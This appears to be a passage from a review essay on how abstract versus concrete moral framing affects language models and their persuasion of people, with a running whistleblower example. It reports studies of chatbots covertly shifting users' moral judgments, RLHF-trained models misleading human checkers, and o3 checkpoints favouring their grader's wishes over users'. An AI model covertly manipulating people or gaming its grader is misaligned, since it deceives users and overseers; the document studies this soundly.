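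This may have less to do with hypocrisy than the title suggests. The ten models' choices correlated with one another at 0.99 or higher, and just as closely with the average human choices. One explanation is that some values produce better advice in everyday situations. A person can care about tradition and still ignore it when deciding how to pay off a loan. However, Huang and colleagues found that models were slightly worse at choosing an action as someone who holds a given value than at identifying the action that best expresses it, by at most 6.6 percentage points.

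In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report contradiction rates of up to 78 percent. They gave three open models four scenarios, each with three comments in the style of one ethical theory, and looked for contradictions between the answers. The 78 percent figure represents seven of nine pairs of answers, all about one scenario under one theory. The next highest rate was 33 percent, and across all scenarios and theories, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18 percent.

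That scenario does contain something like an upward shift. A dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. One prompt presents the lie as a violation of "the universal duty to always tell the truth" and asks whether this is morally correct. Another presents telling her the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. In the example that Nokhiz and colleagues work through, Llama leans towards defending the lie both times. They count a conflict because one verdict depends on motives and consequences and the other on weighing honesty against harm, but one could hold both views without contradiction. The example suggests that Llama kept roughly the same opinion even when the prompt described the lie as a breach of universal duty.

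### Models that listen to advocates

Two studies look at how models respond to argument, rather than to a single rewording of a case. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had models reason about moral questions in four steps and used another model to identify the ethical theory behind each step. From one step to the next, the main theory changed more than half the time. Lines of reasoning that often changed theory were 1.29 times as susceptible to persuasive attacks as stable ones.

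That modest difference doesn't show that the changes made the models easier to persuade, because hard cases could cause both the changes and the persuasion. In a separate test with step-by-step reasoning, models matched the benchmark's answers 60.8 percent of the time when they could draw on any theory and 53.4 percent when they had to use only one. A judge in Dana's case probably should consider her promise, the consequences and her character, even if this gives a clever speaker more ways to persuade the judge.

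Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a good judge must be open to persuasion without letting the better advocate win regardless of the merits. They chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so competent experts had already disagreed about the answer. Some models, with varying skill, wrote arguments for each side, and other models decided the cases. If a model's decision changes with the advocate while the law and facts stay the same, the advocate's skill is influencing the outcome.

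Suttle and Lillis also find that a model appears more or less persuadable depending on whether it hears both sides or only one. This matters for Dana's case because most tests of framing give a model one slanted description and no reply. Her critic's word "betrayal" might have less effect if her defender could answer it, or the two labels might cancel out and leave the judge with little basis for a decision. Suttle and Lillis's design separates the legal content of an argument from its rhetorical form, but it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the level of description.

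### Does concrete harm matter more than moral vocabulary?

If a model responds more to descriptions of harm than to moral words, Dana's defender might gain more by mentioning the injured child than her critic would by mentioning betrayal. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) similarly conjecture that a concrete choice about harm to identifiable people makes activity related to ethics more prominent inside a model, and that moral vocabulary doesn't.

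Researchers gave 54 prompts to the small Llama model that Hwang and colleagues also tested. In 31 of them, a runaway trolley would kill five people unless someone diverted it to kill one. The other 23 were classic dilemmas, policy questions, general questions about ethics and role-playing scenarios. A tool called Transluce listed the model's most active neurons, which are small processing units, with an automatically written description of what each one responds to. Neurons whose descriptions mentioned ethics made up about 5 percent of the list in every group of prompts. But the highest-ranked of these neurons was typically third on the list for the trolley prompts and ninth for the others.

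The conjecture would explain this difference, but so would several other things. The trolley prompts are variations on a single story, so the result may reflect something specific to it. Because the story is a famous example in ethics, a neuron that responds to trolleys could have received an ethical description. Dasdan and colleagues mention overlapping words, counting and learned caution as alternatives. They kept one response per prompt, didn't check the descriptions individually, and didn't change any neuron's activity to see whether the verdict changed. A neuron can be very active without influencing the answer. They call the study exploratory and present the conjecture as something for others to test.

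Sauter and Schirmer's finding that descriptions of suffering change verdicts fits the conjecture, but it concerns answers rather than neurons. A direct test would describe the same harm with and without moral words, and use the same moral words with and without a concrete harm.

### When is a changed verdict a mistake?

A model makes a mistake if it changes its verdict when a new description gives it no reason to. If the description adds a relevant fact, such as that nobody else could have prevented the harm, the model may need to change its verdict. A model that judged Dana the same way whether or not the brake tests were falsified would have a flip rate of zero, but it would be ignoring a fact that matters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva similarly distinguish edits that preserve a dilemma from edits that add to it, and expect verdicts to stay the same only when the dilemma is preserved.

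Wording can also be evidence when facts are missing. A listener who knows nothing else about what Dana did learns something from the word "theft". Similarly, a model told only that she betrayed her employer's trust can reasonably reach a different verdict than if it were told only that she protected the public. An experiment meant to find errors should therefore give the model all the agreed facts with each description. If the verdict still changes more often than it does under neutral paraphrase, the model is responding to the description itself. At least one of the two verdicts is then wrong, unless the case is so close that either would be reasonable.

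Conflicts between principles and cases need a similar check. Like the voters who believed in free speech but would silence a communist, a model that rates loyalty as important and then sides with Dana hasn't necessarily contradicted itself. It would contradict itself if it had also agreed that employees must never disclose confidential papers. Most value questionnaires only measure how much something matters, so a mismatch between a model's answers and its choices is weak evidence of inconsistency.

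Sometimes people agree that two descriptions differ but dispute whether the difference matters, such as whether the people someone saves are family or strangers. No experiment can settle that dispute, but the swap test can show whether a model applies the difference consistently. If a model excuses Dana because she had no regulator to turn to, but condemns the campaign group's employee in the same position, something other than the missing regulator decided its judgment of Dana.

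## Do language models use such shifts to persuade, and does training teach them to?

If someone asks a chatbot whether Dana did wrong, it may bring up her promise, the falsified brake tests or loyalty in general, and its answer may change the person's opinion. The evidence that models can change people's moral judgments is fairly good. There is much less evidence on the separate question of whether their moral arguments shift between abstract and concrete, and only indirect evidence on whether training for approval makes these shifts more common.

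### Can a chatbot change someone's moral judgment?

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight fairly mild wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the same act again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without saying so. It argued for leniency if the participant had given more than 5 and for severity if they had given less. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

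When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. Only 26 of the participants who came back had given any rating low enough for the chatbot to raise. Their average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. After the harmless chats, the ratings did not change significantly.

Teng and colleagues say that the effects grew over the two weeks, but the evidence for this growth is weaker than the evidence for the immediate effect. The effect sizes were larger after two weeks than at the end of the conversation, but the change was not statistically significant in either direction. Ratings that had started high also fell over those two weeks among people who had the harmless chats, probably because people who give an unusually high answer tend to give a more ordinary one next time.

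Another problem is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Thinking about the manager for five minutes might moderate an extreme judgment even without any persuasion, and a chat about cats doesn't rule this out. A better comparison would be a chatbot that discussed the manager without trying to change the rating. Participants also found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants didn't notice the persuasion. But people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still find that person convincing.

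We can learn more about shifts from the chatbot's instructions than from the ratings. To make a judgment harsher, the chatbot had to emphasize factors such as foreseeable harm, the duties of the person's role and the alternatives they had neglected. To make it more lenient, the chatbot had to emphasize motives, pressure from the situation and whether the consequences could be reversed. In each round it offered a comparison and one or two common-sense principles. A chatbot following these instructions could easily shift from the manager to the more abstract duties of everyone who hires staff, or to the more concrete family pressure on this particular manager.

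But many of these considerations are good reasons to change one's mind. A chatbot that asked whether Dana had neglected an alternative, such as going to a regulator, would be raising the best question in her case. The experiment shows that the chatbot's approach as a whole persuaded people, but it doesn't show that an unfair shift did. Teng and colleagues recorded the conversations, so someone could count how often the chatbot changed the level of description and check whether ratings moved further when it did.

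Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, looked for a broader change, in how people weigh moral rules against results. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that reasoned from duties, as deontologists do, and one that reasoned from overall welfare, as utilitarians do. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged each dilemma afterwards. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to a better overall result, while in the other ten it doesn't, so both theories reject it.

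With this design, researchers can score each way of thinking separately. In the standard calculation, the utilitarian score is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the harm does no good overall, minus the share they reject when it does. Someone who ignored results would reject both kinds equally often and score zero. The deontological score is the share they reject when the harm does good, divided by one minus the utilitarian score. For example, a person who rejects 90% of the harms that do no good overall and 50% of those that do has a utilitarian score of 0.4 and a deontological score of 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83.

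In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, then with a chatbot a week later, and then alone again after two more weeks. The duty-based chatbot raised its users' deontological scores and left their utilitarian scores about the same, while the welfare-based chatbot did the reverse. Both gains remained two weeks later, although the deontological one had shrunk. The experiment had no control group without a chatbot, but practice alone can't explain why the two groups moved in different directions. Memory may explain some of the persistence, since people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time.

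In a second experiment, with 274 Americans, Lyu and colleagues added a group that had no chatbot and again found that each chatbot raised the matching score. Participants then gave their views on 11 proposed policies, such as compulsory vaccination and restrictions on guns, which the chatbots had not been asked to discuss. The researchers estimated that the duty-based chatbot, by raising deontological scores, made people less willing to vote for each of them. They found no such effect for the welfare-based chatbot. They suggest that people who worry about breaking moral rules prefer to leave things as they are. This is plausible, but the estimate assumes that nothing else about the conversations influenced both the scores and the votes.

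The two chatbots argued from different principles, but "keep your promises" and "do whatever helps people most" are about equally abstract. Dana's critic would like listeners to judge her by the first principle, while her defender would prefer the second. These experiments suggest that a chatbot could help either of them. They don't show whether a principle persuades listeners more easily than a plain description of the act.

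Models can also influence what people do, at least when little is at stake. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed two groups of about 650 people short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Participants could give away a bonus of ten cents, and they gave slightly more in response to posts written by GPT-4.5 than to those written by people. Such a donation doesn't require anyone to change their mind about right and wrong, so this finding adds little to the other two results.

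### A shift that two models made together

One transcript from *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) contains a clear shift toward abstract framing. In the study, copies of the same model discussed moral dilemmas in pairs or threes and rated how acceptable an act was from 1 to 7. In the dilemma from this transcript, an enemy forces a parent to choose which of two children to hand over for experiments. One copy says the choice is horrific but also "a profound test of humanity's capacity for love, sacrifice, and resilience". Both copies then treat "moral resilience" as a reason to find the choice more acceptable. By the end, one has raised its rating from 6 to 7.

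This fails the test of whether the case has the feature that makes the category good. Resilience is admirable because it helps people recover, but it has no bearing on whether the parent should have chosen, since a parent who refused to choose would need just as much of it. The copies also mention that the enemy coerced the parent, which is a good reason for leniency. A reader who agreed with the final rating might not notice which reason had persuaded them.

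A single transcript can show that models make such a move, but it can't show how often they do. In the main experiment, all six models were more willing to approve of directly harming one person to help several when they were in groups than when they were alone, though for GPT-4.1 this was true only in groups of three. Keshmirian and colleagues checked whether the wording of the arguments could explain the models' ratings. To measure concreteness, they used a list of English words that people had rated from 1 (most abstract) to 5 (most concrete), and averaged the scores of the words in each argument.

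The averages ran from 2 to 2.6, so the arguments were fairly abstract, and they were much the same whether a model argued alone or in a group. The scores had almost no relation to how acceptable the model rated the act, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.08. Even the largest of these accounts for less than one percent of the variation in the ratings. A measure of how much of an argument concerned harm correlated slightly more strongly with the ratings, between −0.16 and −0.19, with more focus on harm tending to accompany lower ratings.

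Abstraction may still affect models' moral arguments. Keshmirian and colleagues point out that the scores varied very little, which makes any relation hard to detect. The averages also hide shifts within an argument. One that begins with a child's face and ends with the resilience of humanity could have the same average as one that stays at a middle level throughout. And the scores measure concreteness, which is separate from generality.

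### Other reasons why models persuade

If models persuade people for reasons unrelated to how abstract or concrete their arguments are, a persuasive answer is not evidence of a shift between the two. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer quiz questions with two possible answers each. Most participants had a partner who tried to persuade them to choose the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them.

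When Claude argued for an answer, people gave that answer 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent when a human partner argued for it. The gap was larger when the answer was wrong, with 45.7 percent following Claude and 35.4 percent following a human. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human partners, and used longer sentences and harder words. Liu and colleagues compared five features of the messages in one analysis, and only Claude's use of words like "absolutely" and "completely" significantly helped to explain its advantage, accounting for roughly a sixth of it. Claude hedged less than the human partners, but hedging didn't predict whether people followed the advice.

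Liu and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and they warn that such words may just accompany something they didn't measure. DeepSeek v3 used them even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. The result is still a useful warning for studying moral arguments. Adding "absolutely" to "Dana betrayed her employer" makes the accusation sound surer but no more general. If a model's general accusations also sound surer than its specific ones, people may be persuaded by the confidence rather than the generality.

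Claude's advantage over the human partners also shrank with experience, starting at about 13 percentage points and falling by about one point with each question. People followed Claude's advice less often after it had argued for a wrong answer while they stuck confidently to the right one. In a quiz, people sometimes know enough to catch an error. A listener who hears only that Dana betrayed a trust may never get that reason to doubt the speaker, because the statement isn't false.

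Models also use persuasive techniques without being asked. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, turned 40 Reddit posts about politics, marketing, mental health and general knowledge into questions, and had five models answer them in conversations with simulated users. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. It found at least one in all but three of 7,657 replies, compared with 63 percent of the human comments on the same posts. But the list includes encouragement and logical argument, so only a very bare answer would contain none of them.

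The label closest to this topic is "framing", which appeared in 34 percent of the models' replies and about 5 percent of the human comments. It became more common when Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, while questions inviting the user to reflect became much rarer. However, one of their examples of framing, telling a smoker that "the good news" is how much quitting would reduce the risk, puts a fact in a hopeful light without making it more or less general. The labelling was also unreliable, with a precision of only 58 percent against expert annotators. The figures suggest that models often put things in a favourable light, but the share of replies that changed the level of description could be anything from very small to 34 percent or more.

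### Many values in one speech

In a debate, speakers can appeal to several values without saying which matters most. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared human debates on 60 topics from Chinese competitions with debates on the same topics by five AI systems. They had a model score each argument for ten broad values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. They then measured how widely each speech spread its appeals using entropy, which is zero if a speech appeals to only one value and rises as it divides its appeals more evenly among several.

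The average was 1.25 for human speeches and between 1.47 and 1.55 for the AI systems. The difference remained after Li and colleagues controlled for factors such as length and repetition. Experienced student debaters, who didn't know which debates were human, rated the values in GPT-5.4's debates as slightly clearer than those in human debates. But when they compared a human debate with an AI one, they picked the human debate as more focused 74 percent of the time.

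A speech of this kind could be hard to answer for the same reason as "That is theft". If an AI critic said that Dana had been disloyal, put her colleagues' jobs at risk and ignored proper procedures, her defender would need a separate reply to each charge. However, Li and colleagues describe a wide spread without treating it as a fault, and it may just mean that the speaker has considered more of what matters.

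The AI systems changed the values they appealed to less from one speech to the next than the human debaters did. This is weak evidence against the idea that they keep switching moral framings, but it doesn't rule out shifts between abstract and concrete claims. A critic could move from "Dana broke clause nine of her contract" to "Dana has no respect for rules" and back while appealing to the same value each time, so a motte-and-bailey argument might look consistent.

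### How approval could reinforce an unfair shift

Training for approval can teach a model to use these shifts without rewarding unfairness as such. Suppose a model answers many questions like the one about Dana, and some of its answers, by chance or imitation, move from describing the act to putting it in a flattering or damning category. If the judge scores those answers higher on average, the model will learn to use the shift more often.

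A simplified model makes the conditions clear. Let *p* be the share of answers that contain the shift, *A* the average score of those answers and *B* the average score of the rest. The model's expected score is *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*. If a single adjustable number sets the odds that the model uses the shift, training to raise the expected score pushes that number by an amount proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)(*A* − *B*).

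Whether the shift is fair affects this formula only through the judge's scores. If the judge favors the shift, *A* is greater than *B* and training makes it more common, but if the judge recognizes the tactic and marks it down, training makes it rarer. If the model never uses the shift, *p* is zero and training can't reinforce it. Training changes the shift's frequency fastest when about half the answers contain it, so a rare shift may spread slowly at first and then much faster.

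Real training adjusts billions of numbers and gives one score to a whole answer. A shift could therefore spread even if the judge doesn't care about it, as long as it tends to appear in answers the judge likes for being clear or well organized. Fair methods of argument spread the same way. A judge who likes good counterexamples will teach the model to look for them, and some will expose bad principles.

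Whether training makes unfair shifts more common depends on what judges reward. In FRAGILE, loaded wording changed many of the small models' decisions, so a model acting as judge could plausibly reward some unfair framings. But FRAGILE didn't vary how general the framing was, and a judge might well prefer a detailed account of Dana's case to a sentence about betrayal.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that people's approval can rise without the answers becoming more correct. Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages or write computer programs, using rewards meant to stand in for human approval. After the training, people with only a few minutes to check the work were convinced more often, although the models had not become better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers these people accepted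 rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Some of the models' arguments for wrong answers cited only the evidence that supported those answers. That resembles the critic's choice of the clerk who leaked patients' records, but Wen and colleagues studied tasks with correct answers, and a moral dispute may have none that everyone accepts.

The models in this account could pick up a habit that scores well without knowing anything about the judge. A model could also learn to work out what its grader wants and provide it. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this with versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what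 the grader wanted more often.

A model that aims to please its grader could adapt its moral rhetoric to whoever is judging. It might speak of betrayal to a grader who seems to value loyalty, and of protecting the public to one who seems to care more about safety, even if neither phrase had often won approval before. Højmark and colleagues tested whose wishes the models followed, but they did not test how the models argued.

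### Learning a position from the wording of a text

A model can also learn from moral language that nobody has scored. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) asked how the wording of texts about animals affects a model trained to predict them. They wrote pairs of short passages meant to differ in only one feature, such as whether they used moral words. For each feature, they trained one copy of a model on 100 passages with the feature and another on 100 matching passages without it. They used two models that had not been trained as assistants, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, and repeated everything five times with different random settings.

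They then gave each copy 50 questions with two possible endings. One ending favoured animal welfare, while the other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion in similar words. The preference score is the average log-probability a copy assigned to each piece of the favourable ending, minus the same average for the other ending. Before this training, Llama scored 0.774, which means it assigned the pieces of the favourable ending about twice the probability on average. Mistral scored 0.594. The table shows how much higher or lower a copy scored if its passages had the feature.

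| Feature of the training passages | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Assertive certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Concrete sensory description | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, but learns only the scene when the text just describes a scene. They advise people who write about animal welfare to assert their position. If the same is true of whistleblowing, a model trained on articles that call leaks "betrayals" would be more likely to condemn Dana than one trained on plain reports of what leakers did.

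However, the passages don't isolate the level of description. In one concrete passage, a worker feels the cold steel of a vent panel and hears a trapped animal's claws scraping. In its counterpart, the worker "accessed the ventilation panel" and perceived the animal's movement. Both describe one particular event, so they differ mostly in vividness. Vividness doesn't always weaken the position either, because passages about a badly injured animal strengthened it. As with Sauter and Schirmer's descriptions of suffering, detail about the harm seems to have a different effect from detail about the surroundings.

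The moral passages sometimes differed from the neutral ones in their reasons as well as their wording. In one moral passage, there is a moral duty to free trapped animals, and neglecting them is a form of cruelty. The neutral version describes a protocol for removing the animals because leaving them there increases the risk of obstruction and contamination. It omits the animals' interests along with the word "cruelty", so a model trained on it learns that trapped animals are a problem for the building.

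"Weakened" also needs qualifying, because Llama's score fell after both kinds of passage, from 0.774 to 0.679 after the concrete ones and to 0.742 after the drier ones. Most of the copies lost some of their original preference whatever the wording. Moral vocabulary was one of the few features that raised the score above its starting point, to 0.891. The effects were mostly smaller in Mistral, the larger model. All five repetitions used the same passages, so they show that the results hold despite random differences in training, but not that other passages would give the same results.

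No judge rewarded the models in Brazilek and Dunn's experiment, so it is evidence about the effects of imitation rather than approval. The test also measured which conclusion the models preferred, not how they argued for it. A model might learn from a thousand articles that leaking is betrayal and still explain its view of Dana in careful, specific terms.

### Comparing a model before, during and after training

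The most direct way to test the claim about training would be to compare versions of one model saved before, during and after approval training. Researchers would give every version the same disputed cases, with all the agreed facts, and ask it to argue for each side and also to answer in its own way. People who didn't know which version had written an answer would mark every upward or downward shift. They would also judge whether the feature that makes the category good or bad was present in the case, because a rise in fair counterexamples would not be a concern.

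Approval training may also make answers longer and more confident, so the researchers would need to count shifts relative to length and record words like "absolutely" separately. They would also need to train a second copy of the starting model just as much on the same questions, but with a reward that didn't depend on how persuasive its moral arguments were. If unfair shifts became equally common in both copies, the judge's approval wouldn't be the explanation.

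The last step would be to estimate *A* − *B* in the formula above by showing the judge pairs of answers that differ only in whether they contain the shift. If the judge prefers the answers with unfair shifts, and these shifts become more common only in the copy trained for that judge's approval, there would be good reason to think that the training taught them. If they become more common although the judge is indifferent to them, they are probably increasing along with something else the judge likes. If the judge prefers them but they don't become more common, the model may have gained approval more easily in another way.

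## How can the shifts be measured?

To find out whether training makes a model shift between abstract and concrete framings more often, researchers need a reliable way to recognize these shifts, preferably in thousands of arguments. They can already measure how abstract a text is, how it moralizes and how it might bias a reader. But these methods were designed for other purposes, and each misses something that matters in Dana's case.

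### Rating single words

The simplest method is to look up each word in a list of concreteness ratings and average the ratings. For *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman had more than 4,000 people rate words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). They told raters that a concrete word, such as "couch", refers to something people can experience through their senses or actions, while an abstract word, such as "justice", has to be explained with other words. The published list covers 37,058 words and 2,896 two-word expressions.

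A computer can score a million sentences this way in minutes, and the ratings are stable, correlating at 0.92 with an older set. But a claim about one killing can get the same score as a claim about killing in general, because "killing" has the same rating in "this killing was wrong" and "killing is wrong". The list also leaves out proper names and most plurals, so a program that reduced words to their dictionary forms would find little difference between "Dana broke a promise" and "people break promises".

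The ratings have other oddities. The raters thought mostly of sight and touch, so "noisy" scored only 1.69, although people can hear noise. "Loving" scored 1.73 and "sailing" 4.17, although far more people have experienced love than sailing. Reijnierse, Burgers and colleagues, in *How polysemy affects concreteness ratings*, point out that most studies present words in isolation, so a rating may mix several meanings. A single rating for "leak" would have to cover both water dripping from a pipe and an employee disclosing a memo.

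Generality has to be measured separately from concreteness. Bolognesi and colleagues measured it using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree, with "furniture" above "table". They scored each noun by how many steps separate it from the top of the tree and from the most specific words below it. Among more than 13,000 nouns, this score was only moderately correlated with concreteness. It can show that "theft" is more specific than "wrongdoing", which a concreteness rating can't. But it measures the generality of a word rather than of a claim, so "theft" would get the same score whether a speaker condemned one theft or all theft.

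### Rating descriptions of people

Psychologists who study how people describe one another usually use the linguistic category model, which Semin and Fiedler (1988) introduced in *The Cognitive Functions of Linguistic Categories in Describing Persons*. It sorts verbs and adjectives into four levels. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (2025) illustrates the levels with the series "A hits B", "A hurts B", "A hates B" and "A is aggressive".

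"Hits" is a descriptive action verb. All the acts it covers share a physical feature, just as every kiss involves the mouth. "Hurts" is an interpretive action verb, since the many ways to hurt someone may have nothing physical in common. "Hates" is a state verb, which describes a state of mind that nobody else can observe directly. "Aggressive" is an adjective, which describes what A is like in general without mentioning any event.

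Semin and Fiedler asked 80 students to rate short sentences containing 72 such words. Sentences with more abstract words seemed to describe more lasting qualities, reveal less about a particular situation, and be more likely to cause disagreement. They also tended to seem harder to verify, although sentences with state verbs seemed hardest of all. A statistical analysis using only these ratings put 61 of the 72 words in the right category.

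This helps explain why "Dana is disloyal" is harder to answer than "Dana phoned a journalist". Someone can check the phone records, but disloyalty is supposed to be a lasting trait, and no single event proves or disproves it. However, listeners seem to know such claims are disputable, so a careful listener may give them less weight.

To score a text, researchers count the words in each category and take a weighted average. *A Preliminary Investigation into Effects of Linguistic Abstraction* follows the model's manual in giving descriptive verbs 1 point, state verbs 3 and adjectives 4, which leaves 2 for interpretive verbs. If *D*, *I*, *S* and *A* are the numbers of descriptive verbs, interpretive verbs, state verbs and adjectives, the score is

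(*D* + 2*I* + 3*S* + 4*A*) / (*D* + *I* + *S* + *A*).

Suppose Dana's critic says, "She phoned a journalist. She betrayed her employer. She detests her boss. She is disloyal." He has used one word from each category, so his score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4, or 2.5. He would get the same score if he said the sentences in reverse order, or if he used only words from the two middle categories, in equal numbers. To detect a shift, a researcher has to score each sentence or turn separately and compare the scores, which here rise by three points from "phoned" to "disloyal".

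Seih, Beier and Pennebaker automated the scoring in *Development and examination of the linguistic category model*, using a dictionary of verbs and a program that finds adjectives. Researchers could therefore score many debates without the time and expense of having people classify every word.

The model's best-known use is the study of bias between groups. Anne Maass and colleagues reported in 1989 that people describe an outsider's bad act more abstractly than the same act by a member of their own group, and an outsider's good act more concretely. This pattern is called the linguistic intergroup bias. Fiedler et al. (2003) explain that abstract terms convey more stable and global information about a person. Calling an outsider "aggressive" leads us to expect more aggression, while saying a friend "pushed someone" describes what may have been a one-time act.

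This finding suggests a way to quantify part of the swap test. Suppose the critic calls Dana "disloyal", but when an employee of a group he dislikes does the same thing, he says that employee "phoned a journalist". The first description scores 4 and the second scores 1. A consistent gap of this kind across many matched cases would show that how abstractly he describes people's behaviour depends on whose side they are on. It wouldn't show that he does this deliberately, because people may simply use abstract terms for behaviour they expected.

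The linguistic category model still misses much of the argument about Dana. "Betrayed" and "protected" both seem to be interpretive verbs, so the accusation and the defence get the same score. That is reasonable for a measure of how abstract the wording is, but the researcher needs another measure to record that one condemns Dana and the other praises her. "That is theft" gets no score because it contains no verb or adjective describing a person. Semin and Fiedler left nouns out of their studies, although they suggested treating "thief" like an adjective when a speaker uses it to say what someone is.

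The model also has no category for principles. "Dana betrayed her employer" and "employees sometimes betray their employers" both score 2. When the critic brings up the clerk who leaked patients' records, he may describe the clerk as concretely as he described Dana, in which case the score would not change even though he has moved to another case. A researcher who relied on the score would miss most downward shifts.

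### Labelled texts and benchmarks

Researchers can have people read whole passages and label what the writer is doing, instead of scoring words. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Moralization Corpus* for 11,503 short German passages from sources such as parliamentary debates, court reports and Wikipedia discussions. They define a moralization as an argument that invokes a moral value to justify a demand. One of their examples is "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals." A passage that only reports research on child poverty isn't a moralization, even if it contains moral words.

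In each moralization, annotators marked the values, the demand and the parties involved, and recorded whether each party was an individual, a social group, an institution or people in general. These party categories are the closest the corpus comes to labelling the level of description. A researcher could use them to look for passages that begin with one employee and end with employees everywhere. But the passages are only about five sentences long, and the corpus doesn't label changes from one sentence or speaker to the next.

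When two annotators independently decided whether a passage was a moralization, their agreement was 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Becker and colleagues scored language models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the right items and few wrong ones. The best of five models reached an average F1 of 0.78 at recognizing moralizations, but no model did better than about 0.20 at marking the exact words that expressed a value and naming the value. The models were much better at restating the demand, and human raters gave their restatements an average of 4.27 out of 5.

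In a sample of 150 passages, student assistants labeled less than a quarter as moralizations, experts who knew the project better labeled 38 percent, and the models labeled 59 percent. The models often responded to words like "duty" and "responsibility" even when a passage only reported or quoted them. A model used to count moral shifts might therefore count far too many, and a change in its count could reflect only a change in vocabulary.

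In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) tested whether six frontier models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, could find the parts of a news article that might bias a reader, and they found a similar weakness. Trained annotators marked nine kinds of trigger in 50 English articles. One kind uses an identifiable victim to influence the reader, as Dana's defender does with the injured child, and another uses an authority's standing in place of evidence.

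After seeing ten example articles, the models scored between 0.64 and 0.69 at naming which triggers an article contained. Two human annotators scored 0.75 when compared with each other. At locating the triggers, the best model scored 0.22, compared with 0.50 for the humans. For identifiable victims, the models averaged 0.09, though only seven articles contained that trigger.

In one article without any triggers, all six models wrongly marked a plain report of a death toll as an attempt to exploit readers' sensitivity to bad news. The annotators required something more, such as giving negative facts far more weight than positive ones. Better instructions might help, since the models had received only one-line definitions while the annotators had a detailed guide. But if these models were used to find unfair shifts, they might mark every mention of an injured child.

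BAIT's labels also mark passages that are likely to bias readers, but they don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. An annotator can correctly label an appeal to an identifiable victim even if it has no effect on readers, and the evidence that such appeals increase donations is weak.

In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of bad arguments. Their benchmark, LoFa, contains 1,952 factual questions and 19,492 arguments for wrong answers, each built around one of ten fallacies. A model is tested on the questions it answers correctly and still answers correctly after seeing the false claim without an argument. For each of these questions, it reads up to three fallacious arguments and answers again after each one. Its resistance is the share of these questions on which it never switches to the wrong answer.

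The fallacy most like a shift is equivocation, in which a word changes meaning partway through an argument. In one example, the question is which element is most abundant in the earth's crust, and the correct answer is oxygen. The fallacious argument is that an element is truly abundant only if it stands alone, like gold in a vault, so the oxygen trapped in rocks doesn't count. This redefinition of "abundant" resembles Stevenson's persuasive definition.

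After three arguments that relied on equivocation, the largest Llama 3.1 model resisted on 29 percent of the questions, GPT-4 on 80 percent and DeepSeek-V3 on 87 percent. The large Llama resisted circular reasoning on 93 percent, so it did not accept every bad argument. Larger Llama models resisted fallacies better on average, but on equivocation the three sizes scored 26, 20 and 29 percent. Shen and colleagues tested the commercial models in mid-2025, and all of these systems are now old, so the figures are better evidence about differences between fallacies than about current models.

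LoFa has no equivalent of a paraphrase control, because Shen and colleagues didn't test arguments that used the same material without a fallacy. The models that wrote the arguments could use invented facts as well as true ones, so a model that changed its answer may have done so because of an invented fact rather than the fallacy. The benchmark also doesn't cover the harder moral cases, since "Dana betrayed her employer's trust" uses "betrayed" in its ordinary sense.

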